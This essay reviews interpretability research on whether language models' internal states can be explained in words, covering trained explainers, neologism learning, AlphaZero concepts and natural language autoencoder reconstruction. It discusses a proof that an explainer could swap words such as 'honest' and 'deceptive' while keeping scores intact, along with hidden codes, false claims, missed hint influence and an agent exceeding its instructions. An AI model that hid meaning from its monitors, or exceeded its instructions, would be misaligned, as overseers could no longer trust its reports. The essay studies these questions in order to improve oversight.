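Li and colleagues show how much an explainer can gain from training on the right task. They used existing interpretability methods to produce correct answers, then trained language models to give those answers. In one task, the explainer describes what activates a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. In another, it predicts the result of replacing one of a model's activations. For example, the researchers give Qwen3-8B the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether Qwen's answer will change and, if so, to what. In a third task, it predicts how removing a hint will affect Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question.

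| Task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe a feature of Llama-3.1-8B (judge's score out of 100) | 40 | 76 |
| Predict the effect of replacing an activation in Qwen3-8B (exactly right) | 5 percent | 64 percent |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt (exactly right) | 9 percent | 83 percent |

In each row, the explainer is a copy of the model it explains. Untrained models may have scored badly on the last two tasks partly because the tasks were unfamiliar, so the table probably exaggerates how much new information training made reportable. Still, the untrained scores would have been a very poor guide to what these models could learn to say. Llama reached between 71 and 89 percent of its final scores with only 0.8 percent of the feature descriptions.

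The choice of explainer also affected the results. Li and colleagues measured how well descriptions of full activations from Llama-3.1-8B predicted activity on other text. The correlation was 0.50 when the model explained its own activations and 0.21 when Qwen3-8B explained them. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B as explainer, the correlation was 0.13, but it rose to 0.34 when the researchers first trained a linear map to align the two models' activations. Much of the apparent difficulty of describing these activations thus came from a mismatch between the models.

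Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in predicting the effects of prompt edits. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each on data about itself and on data about the other, and training on the other model's data worked just as well. The tasks differ, so both results could be right. The case against current explainers doesn't depend on whether models have privileged access. If they do, researchers should train them to explain themselves, and if they don't, a different and perhaps more capable model can learn to explain them.

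### What would justify a fourth diagnosis

Bazzani and Mossing do not include inexpressibility among their explanations. To add it for some state, researchers would first need good evidence that the activation contains the information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* illustrates the difficulty. It compares an oracle with a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The probe scored 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers tested it on its training data. It may have memorized those examples, in which case the oracle missed nothing. Interventions would provide better evidence because they can show that the model uses the information.

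Researchers would also need to try explainers that read other layers and positions, and explainers trained differently. Different explainers can produce very different descriptions of the same activation. When *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared an oracle's answer with an NLA's explanation of the same activation, the two shared only a minority of their concepts. Some of the unshared concepts may have been invented, but a concept missing from one text may well have appeared in the other.

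Even repeated failure by an explainer would be weak evidence that a state is inexpressible. The Gemma NLA failed to recover some words and still failed on them after training that directly rewarded naming such words, even though all seven test words were as ordinary as "cloud" and "flame". An explainer that fails this persistently on ordinary nouns could also fail on an unfamiliar state that language can express.

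A more basic problem with most of these tests is that researchers need to know the right answer in order to reward an explainer for naming a secret word or to score its answer. An inexpressible state has no right answer in words, so it could never appear in such a test. For such a state, researchers would instead have to judge a text by what it enables a reader to do, such as predict how the model will behave when someone changes the state. They could adapt the prediction tasks of Li and colleagues and of Karvonen and colleagues to do this.

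Such a test would need a standard of comparison, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the model. One option is to train a network to make the same predictions directly from the activation, without producing any text. If that network did well, while human readers did much worse with every kind of explanation and stopped improving as the texts got longer, inexpressibility would be a serious candidate explanation for the gap. The readers would have to be people, since a text that helps only another language model doesn't make the state understandable to humans. In the studies described here, language models did most of the judging.

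### Successes with things that already have names

Better explainers have succeeded only with properties that researchers could already name. Bazzani and Mossing chose age, historical period and native language before they trained anything. The secret words came from a list. Li and colleagues took their feature descriptions from an existing collection of labels. These results show that many failures to describe nameable things can be corrected, which is a good reason to distrust the inference that a state is inexpressible because no explainer has read it. But like the biased searches that Pierucci and colleagues criticize, they cannot rule out information that has no name, and they give no estimate of how much of it a model contains.

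Torrielli and colleagues' best method is especially limited in this way because it requires a list that includes the correct answer. It can choose "leaf" over nineteen other words, but it can't produce a description that isn't on the list. The researchers point out that the hardest and most important case for an auditor is the one without a list, since someone looking for a hidden objective doesn't know in advance what it is.

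Karvonen and colleagues worked with behavior that arose naturally, but they too selected cases that people could describe. Their main evaluation left out effects with no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a small edit to the prompt. They did not expect such effects to be predictable from any property that "a reader could currently articulate". Including them did not change the overall finding, but these are the effects one would study to find unfamiliar distinctions. They also reexamined four published cases in which an NLA had helped researchers explain a model's behavior. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone.

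Some of the improvements may even steer explainers away from describing anything unfamiliar. The judge that Bazzani and Mossing added checks claims against the document and several sampled continuations of it, so it cannot verify claims about the model's inner state, and those claims get no reward. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave their bonus only for words they had chosen in advance. An explainer trained in these ways gets better at saying what its developers can check, but gets little reward for describing a distinction that would take a paragraph to introduce.

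## The reply that language can be extended

Once someone coins a word for a distinction that takes a paragraph to introduce, people can refer to it with that single word, as English speakers now do with "doomscrolling". If a model relies on a distinction for which people have no word, researchers could coin one too, and the gap in the vocabulary would be temporary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpretability researchers should create such words deliberately.

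### Why existing words might not be enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines sort the world into different concepts. One of their examples is a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo may have recognized a pattern that no human had thought of. Nobody has yet worked out what the pattern was, if there was one.

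Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect human and machine concepts to differ even where they seem to match. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". That label encourages people to assume that the neuron matches the human idea of sentiment. A new label would remind them that it probably differs in ways they have yet to discover. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also don't expect the differences to disappear as models improve, since a system that can do things people can't will probably have more concepts that people lack.

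Their title claims more than they argue for. They agree that a longer description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but object that it could be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house whenever they wanted to mention one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument is about convenience, which matters here because a state counts as inexpressible if every adequate text is too long to use. A new word would let people who had read a book about some state discuss it in a sentence, but they would still have to read the book first, and the word would not make the book any shorter or easier.

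Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also point out that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can master what is just beyond their present ability if someone more capable helps them. On this view, a useful new word stands for something that people don't yet understand but could learn.

### How a model learns a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a word w to a model's vocabulary and give it an embedding E_w, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. They then write prompts x that contain the word, and pair each with a response to prefer, y_c, and a response to avoid, y_r. Training adjusts only the new embedding:

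min over E_w of E[L(x, y_c, y_r)]

The loss L falls as the model comes to favor the preferred responses. Every other weight stays fixed, so when the word is absent, the model behaves exactly as before.

Two of their three experiments, all on Google's Gemma model, taught the model a human idea. In one, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met the requested lengths, but with the new word it often did. The other experiment taught Gemma to vary its answers. When asked to guess a number from one to nine, the ordinary model nearly always said five or seven, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20 percent of the time. Ten random guesses would find it 69 percent of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

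The third experiment was meant to teach people something about the model. Gemma rated several of its own responses to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. Gemma responded to a request for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe by declining to provide "recipes that are unsafe or inappropriate". A person could infer that Gemma gives refusals low ratings. But they would learn this from reading the output, and they could have learned the same thing from the low-rated responses without a new word.

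### What models say about their new words

A model can also describe what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained seven new words on a small Gemma model, each from 2,100 examples of a behavior such as flattering the user or answering in one sentence. The examples included no description of the behavior. When asked what the words meant, Gemma described the one for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared such answers to "a digital shrug".

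To test a description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the trained behavior it produced:

gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

The trained words closed 92 percent of the gap on average. Longer descriptions, which a second model wrote from Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word, closed 83 percent. The best of Gemma's one-word synonyms closed 39 percent.

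Some of the synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked on models but would mean little to a person. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma produced a list that included "lack", along with a false claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Yet adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. It also worked on the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", left the length unchanged, so not just any odd word has this effect.

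Other strange synonyms may come from the training setup. The researchers initialized four of the embeddings with the embedding of "single", including the one for answers that overuse the word "like". Gemma's synonyms for that embedding were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 percent of the gap. These synonyms look like traces of the starting point, and people can't learn anything about an unfamiliar concept from them.

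A description can also produce the right score while misleading a human reader. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors or other serious flaws. The long description was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short, or refuse. It closed 127 percent of the gap, more than the trained word did. Someone who relied on it would expect nonsense and might not be prepared for a fluent but false answer.

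Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. When prompted about a word for answers suited to children, the model sometimes coined other words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It defined the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone", which describes the trained behavior well. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the trained word, since that word had appeared only in prompts. They also compared the trained words with plain English instructions. For short answers, both closed about 95 percent of the gap. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 86 percent and the trained word 69 percent.

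English worked well because all these concepts had English descriptions from the start. The researchers had produced the training examples by asking a model for short answers, flattery and so on. The nearest thing to an exception is a word that Hewitt and colleagues trained for responses that were more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger model, Gemini. Gemma produced such a response to 67 percent of test questions when the prompt contained the new word, and to 28 percent when it contained five examples instead. So a model can learn a word for a property that people reading the responses would find hard to describe. The researchers did not test whether a person could learn it too.

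Some later work uses trained words only to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) proposes using them to add skills to a model without changing its weights. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties an unwanted trait to a new word, which developers remove before deploying the model.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, became stronger than any human player by training only on games against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network's activations and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

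They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search. They then looked for a vector v that scored the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every step:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for all t ≤ T

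Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations t moves into the preferred and worse lines, respectively. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. In either case, no one had to specify the concept in advance.

This produced many vectors, which the researchers filtered in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept only if this version then improved on the other positions, and by more than it did after training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they collected the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many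 from human games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters who had won world titles took part. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four per concept. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

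| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. This is encouraging, but with only four puzzles per concept, one lucky answer changes a score by 25 percentage points. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped to rule this out, but Schut and colleagues made such a comparison only for the earlier versions of AlphaZero.

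The concepts may not have been very alien either. A vector passes the novelty filter if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, which can happen even if people already have the ideas behind it. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defense around the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice work. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both familiar ideas, but the combination was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

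The grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play, with no label or description of any concept. In chess notation, that material makes a fairly short text. If they learned the concepts from it, the concepts are not inexpressible. But finding the right move is different from saying what a set of moves has in common. The grandmasters explained individual positions well. One wrote that the bishop move was "clever" because the pawn it provoked became a target for an attack. The researchers had more trouble describing the concept as a whole. They said it involved exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes while improving the placement of one's own pieces, which would fit many plans in chess books. They admit that this description may be incomplete and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. People therefore learned something from the study about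 what the network represents, but the study did not produce an adequate explanation in words.

### "That shade" and "that feature"

Philosophers have debated whether people's experience contains more than their concepts can capture. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans thought that people have fewer color concepts than shades they can tell apart. Someone can see that two greens differ without having a separate concept for each, so experience seems finer-grained than thought.

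John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only the kind of concept that a word like "chartreuse" expresses. A person looking at a sample can also think of its color as "that shade", and this concept is exactly as fine-grained as the experience. *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content* (Bermúdez and Cahen 2024) reports that McDowell later preferred "colored thus", after critics questioned the use of the general concept of a shade. McDowell adds that the phrase expresses a concept only if the person could recognize the shade again, at least for a short time after the sample is gone.

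Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, accepts the condition and uses it against McDowell. People choosing paint may clearly see that two color chips differ and prefer one, then drop both and be unable to tell which one they preferred. They experienced two shades but could not recognize either again, so by McDowell's standard they lacked concepts of them. Another objection is that people must already perceive a shade to point to it and mean it. The phrase "that shade" would then depend on an experience that had its content before the concept was available.

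This second objection is especially serious when "that feature" refers to a pattern in a model's activations. A researcher can point to a vector on a screen, but nobody perceives what the vector represents. McDowell contrasts thinking of a remembered color as "that shade" with thinking of it as the shade of a rose seen on some occasion. A person can still think of it as the rose's shade after forgetting what the color looked like. "That feature" is like the description of the rose's shade, in that it identifies the feature without explaining it.

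People also use many words they don't fully understand by relying on experts. Kelly mentions Fred, who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh. Fred can still talk about arthritis because he means whatever the experts mean by it. People could likewise use a word trained into a model to mean whatever the model means by it. But doctors can explain arthritis and correct Fred's mistake, whereas the only expert on the model's word would be the model people are trying to check, and it may explain the word badly.

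People can, however, perceive the texts that activate a feature and compare them with texts that don't. With enough examples, they might learn to notice the difference. Kelly's paint chips suggest a way to test this. Researchers could hide the activations, show people new texts, including some that narrowly fail to activate the feature, and ask which ones activate it. People who reliably got this right would have the ability McDowell requires, to recognize the feature, and "that feature" would mean more to them than a location in the network. The final round of puzzles in the AlphaZero study was a similar test. If people were still guessing after hundreds of examples, pointing at the feature would have taught them nothing, although a definition might still work.

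### Naming, defining and teaching by example

Chess players call a move a "fork" when one piece attacks two others at once. A beginner can hear the word, read that definition or solve puzzles that contain forks. Each extends what the beginner can talk or think about, but they lead to different abilities. The same is true for someone overseeing an AI system. Suppose researchers find a feature that is often active just before an AI agent exceeds its instructions. No existing phrase fits it, so they call it "brelt".

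With only the name, an overseer can check how often brelt occurs, whether a new version of the agent has more of it, and whether suppressing it makes the agent stay within its instructions. This is useful, just as a blood marker can be useful to a doctor even if nobody knows its function. But the overseer can't learn from the name why brelt and the misbehavior occur together. If the agent moves to a new kind of work, they can't judge whether brelt is still a warning sign, or whether its absence means the agent is safe.

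People can test the claims in a definition. For example, the definition of brelt might be that it is active when the agent treats a rule as no longer binding because the reason for the rule has gone. An overseer could then predict what the agent will do in an untried case, look for exceptions, and argue with a colleague about whether the agent's reasoning is ever acceptable. People can also use definitions to teach a model. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a method that takes a collection of definitions of a concept, replaces every mention of the concept with a new token, and trains only that token's embedding. Using the token in an instruction encourages the behavior it refers to, and negating the token discourages that behavior. People and a model could therefore learn a word from the same definitions, though they might still understand it differently. The main obstacle is that an accurate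 definition may be too long to use.

Examples can teach a distinction that nobody has defined. An overseer who learned brelt this way could pick it out in new transcripts without access to the agent's activations. But they might not be able to give reasons, and a colleague who doubted their judgment would have to study the examples too or take it on trust. The training is also demanding. Schut and colleagues chose some of the best chess players in the world because they thought that perhaps only players at that level could learn AlphaZero's concepts, and most areas of oversight have no equivalent group.

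Learning from examples carries a further risk when the model supplies the answers. In the chess study, the grandmasters counted as right when they agreed with AlphaZero, which was reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than they do. An overseer who practiced until they agreed with an AI agent about which cases were alike would learn to classify cases as the agent does. That would help them predict the agent, but they would still have to decide whether its way of classifying cases was good. Similarly, someone who learned to recognize what Gemma rates as a good response would know which responses Gemma prefers, but not whether those responses are good.

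## What reconstruction scores can and cannot show

Coining new words makes sense only if existing ones leave something out, and NLA reconstruction scores seem to measure how much. If a reconstructor that sees only the text accounts for 70 percent of the variance in a model's activations, 30 percent is missing. That 30 percent isn't a reliable estimate of what language can't express, and even if it keeps shrinking, there could still be a principled ceiling.

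### What the missing variance consists of

Training raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) for the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. With more training, the same two networks could therefore capture in text more than half of the variance they had missed at the start.

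FVE grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. If ten times as many steps added 0.1, going from 0.7 to 0.9 would take a hundred times as many. The curve must eventually flatten because FVE can't exceed 1, but the researchers chose their training budgets for practical reasons, so the score they stopped at doesn't mark a limit.

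The missing share also combines two kinds of error. Let E[h|z] be the average of the activations for which the verbalizer writes the text z, which is the best guess anyone could make from z alone. Then

E‖h − AR(z)‖² = E‖h − E[h|z]‖² + E‖E[h|z] − AR(z)‖²

The term on the far right is error from the reconstructor, because a better reader of the same text would have come closer. Only the middle term measures what the text leaves open, and even that depends on the texts one verbalizer wrote. The verbalizer was limited to fewer than 500 tokens and penalized for straying from the style of its warm start, and its word choices were partly random. A large middle term therefore doesn't show that a state is inexpressible, since that would mean even the best text anyone could write falls short.

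The model may not use some of the missing variance. Squared distance weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, whether the variation is noise or something later layers use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 3.5's entire activation at the line break of the rabbit couplet with a vector rebuilt from the edited explanation. The model consistently rhymed on "mouse", so planning the rhyme didn't require whatever the reconstruction lacked. The same replacement failed on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan matters most at another layer. A broader test of how much the model uses the missing part would replace activations throughout ordinary text and measure how much worse its predictions became. That test wouldn't show whether anyone could describe the missing part.

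FVE can also fail to measure information that a text conveys. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that explanations can distinguish distributions of activations that have the same average. Suppose one text implies that a number is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, while another implies only that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, but the first text rules out far more values. Conversely, even a perfect FVE would not cover everything in the activations, because the researchers rescale them all to the same length, which excludes anything the model encodes in the length.

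Comparing Claude models gives another reason not to treat the missing variance as a measure of what language can't express. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 throughout training, but its explanations did best on four of five tests of whether they revealed known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing found that even within a single model, scores on some auditing tests fall while reconstruction improves.

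### Identifying a state while misdescribing it

A perfect reconstruction score wouldn't rule out a limit on language-based interpretability, since a text can identify an activation without explaining it. Reconstruction tests only what Šekrst and Geld call sufficiency, which means that someone can recover the activation from the text. It doesn't test what they call faithfulness, or whether the text correctly describes the role the state plays.

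In the example of the state that is active on words like "sorry", an explanation could replace the claim about softening bad news with one about estimating the reader's social class, or leave out the state's role. If the reconstruction depends only on the list of words, all three versions score the same. If the clause about the state's role does change the reconstruction, it raises the score when it moves the vector closer to the target, whether or not the clause is true.

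Descriptions of a state's role can have measurable effects. In one experiment, editing an explanation from "reward" to "penalty" and steering the model with the edited version changed the numbers it chose. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but say it leaves open what the state is, because a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions and a simple disposition toward even numbers would all respond to the steering in the same way. This seems right, and it means the evidence for the description came from the steering experiment, not from the reconstruction score.

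They propose using such edits routinely. A researcher would edit the clause about the state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause implies.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* contains a proof that no reconstruction score can guarantee a readable explanation. Let σ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts, such as exchanging "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. The verbalizer AV applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes it before reading:

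(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The two rewritings cancel, so every reconstruction score stays the same, while a person who reads the text now takes the opposite meaning from it. The proof shows that such a code would not lower the scores, but leaves open whether training produces one.

### Hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Removing contradictions or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information. So the NLA explanations probably don't contain much hidden information in their exact wording or order.

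These tests couldn't detect whether "honest" and "deceptive" had been swapped, because a good French translation would keep the wrong word. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely in claims about the input, since training begins from summaries of real text. It helps less with claims about the model's own processing, where the summaries were only another model's guesses.

*On the Monitorability* describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows how little reconstruction constrains the wording of explanations. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible explanations. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but a judge model found only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the ordinary NLA. The ordinary NLA's figure had fallen from 21 percent during reinforcement learning. Nobody has established how accurate the judge was, but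 its errors would have to differ greatly between the two NLAs to explain a tenfold difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims directly by having Haiku 4.5 extract statements about the input from Opus 4.6's explanations and check them against the text. Statements about general themes were true more often than those about names or quotations. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighboring tokens. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat while FVE rose. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Lek and colleagues found that unsupported details increased under this kind of training. The studies differ in their models and methods, but neither found the decline one would expect if better reconstruction required more accurate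 text.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim hurt more if it was related to the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor can weakly distinguish true claims from false ones. Šekrst and Geld think it responds to how close a claim is to the truth, so a false detail about the right dynasty can still help reconstruction. Their reading better explains why related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones, although both trends were noisy. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether the reconstructor can tell a true account of the model's processing from a false one.

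### Where a correct answer comes from

Even when a verbalization is true, the information in it may not have come from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without further training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. A common benchmark tests for facts connected with the input, such as the currency of a country it mentions. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64 percent correctly and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model also scored 64 percent when given only the input text and the question. Ministral 8B scored higher with the text alone than either method did.

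The researchers then trained a separate network to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact. Good performance on this benchmark therefore requires only that the activations preserve the input.

To test whether the answers reflected the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained a target model on their biographies. When the verbalizer had not seen the biographies, neither method answered any question correctly. But the activations may have contained little of the information, since a linear probe scored only 18 to 38 percent in a related experiment with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The zero score is therefore limited evidence that the methods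 failed to read the activations. The reverse experiment is better evidence that answers can come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. A verbalizer trained on the biographies gave correct answers 12 to 50 percent of the time about a target model that had never seen them, so it must have recognized the names and supplied the rest from its own training.

The NLA verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so it is especially hard to separate the information it already has from the target's. A correct explanation may come from information stored in the verbalizer, in which case it doesn't show that the state is expressible. If an explanation is wrong or missing, the verbalizer may simply lack the relevant information.

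### Recognizing an activation and judging an account of it

*On the Monitorability* explains the gap between reconstruction and oversight with two games from research on how artificial agents develop languages. In a generative game, a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener tries to rebuild the object from it. NLA training is a generative game. In a discriminative game, the listener must pick the right candidate from several. An overseer deciding which account of a model is true is playing a discriminative game with a speaker trained only for the generative one.

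Many descriptions of an activation can be true, and some, such as "the model is processing text", are true of every activation. The study therefore tests whether explanations help a reader reject specific false descriptions. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote short true descriptions and up to eight false versions of each, changing one or two claims. A judge model then read the NLA's explanation and chose the description that best fit it.

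The rivals can give themselves away through their wording, so the study repeats each test with an explanation from a different conversation. If A is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting half, and A₀ is the same share with the wrong explanation, then

gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A gain of 0 percent means the explanation didn't help the judge, and 100 percent means the judge always chose correctly. When the wrong answers were true accounts of other conversations, most methods of reading Qwen's explanations or activations had gains of 58 to 74 percent. When they were altered accounts of the same conversation, the judge's gain was 12 percent with Qwen's explanations and about 25 percent with Gemma's. It was nearly 100 percent when the judge read the transcript instead.

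This fits the argument that reconstruction teaches an NLA to identify activations without describing them accurately. But the transcript can contain details that the activation lacks. If Y is whether an account is true, Z the explanation, h the activation and T the transcript, and T alone settles Y, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;T)

Here I is the information two things share. A probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17 percent, and only 5 percent when the researchers paraphrased the true account. Much of the detail may therefore have disappeared before the verbalizer received any input.

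A second experiment addresses this problem. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Only a separate run without the hint could show which had happened. A linear probe on the activations separated the cases with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. Yet none of the explanations for either model mentioned a hint, and no method of reading them had a gain above 8 percent.

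Bazzani and Mossing had suspected that the influence of a hint might be absent from activations, but here, with different models and hints, at least some of it was present and went unread. It is also easy to express, since "the hint changed the answer" is enough.

Sood found a similar gap in the NLAs for two small open models in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. In one test, the prompt stated that most people had chosen a certain option. A classifier using the words of the explanations identified the model's answer almost perfectly, but scored only 0.577 on whether the pressure had changed that answer. A probe on the activations scored 0.859 on the same question. The gap was smaller with other kinds of pressure, sometimes less than 0.1.

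Sood then added a sentence to each explanation saying whether the user's opinion had influenced the model. A true sentence improved reconstruction no more than a false one, and both did worse than an irrelevant sentence. Sood infers that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting influence. This may be because the two networks learn together. If the verbalizer rarely mentions influence, the reconstructor doesn't learn to use such statements, so the verbalizer isn't rewarded for making them. A different training method could break this cycle without changing the activations or English.

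### A test for inexpressible states

A fair test would start with a state that meets Pierucci and colleagues' conditions for a xeno-representation, meaning that researchers can find it again on new text and that changing it affects the model more than a random change does. A classifier should also be able to detect the state from activations on new inputs.

Researchers would then try to explain the state in texts of increasing length, perhaps from a hundred words to ten thousand. They would use explainers rewarded for helping readers rather than for reconstruction, and people could write some of the texts. Human readers are needed partly because judge models can miss plain clues. When Sood planted a telltale word in every explanation from one of two groups, a judge model comparing pairs picked correctly 43 percent of the time for one NLA and 70.5 percent for the other, compared with the 50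 percent expected from guessing.

After training in whatever field the state seems to involve, the readers would predict which new inputs, including near misses, activate it and what the model would do without it. The score for a text of length L could take the same form as the gain in *On the Monitorability*:

G(L) = (P_text − P_other) / (P_network − P_other)

P_text is the readers' accuracy with the explanation, P_other is their accuracy with an explanation of an unrelated state, and P_network is the accuracy of a network trained to answer the same questions from the activations. A test based on Šekrst and Geld's point would give some readers a version of the explanation with a false account of the state's role. If those readers predicted the effects of removing the state as well as the readers with the original version did, the original account of its role would have taught readers nothing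 they could use.

The test would also need states whose difficulty researchers know in advance. They could train a model to follow a rule that takes one page to state, and check that readers learn it. They could also have the model memorize an arbitrary list of 100,000 names, which no short text could reproduce. A reader who learns that the list is arbitrary understands that state quite well but still can't predict which names are on it. If G is low, researchers would therefore also need to check whether the distinction has any pattern to understand.

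| Result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The state fails to reappear, or changing it has no special effect | The candidate was noise, or the model doesn't use it |
| A stronger explainer succeeds at the same length | The state was unread |
| Only longer texts succeed | Language can express the state, but at a cost that may be too high for routine use |
| Readers fail with every text but learn from examples | People can acquire the distinction, and a new word might help them discuss it |
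| Language models succeed with a text that people can't use | The text carries the information, but in a code or with background that people lack |
| Readers fail with texts and examples, and G stops rising with length while the network still does well | The state is a serious candidate for inexpressibility |

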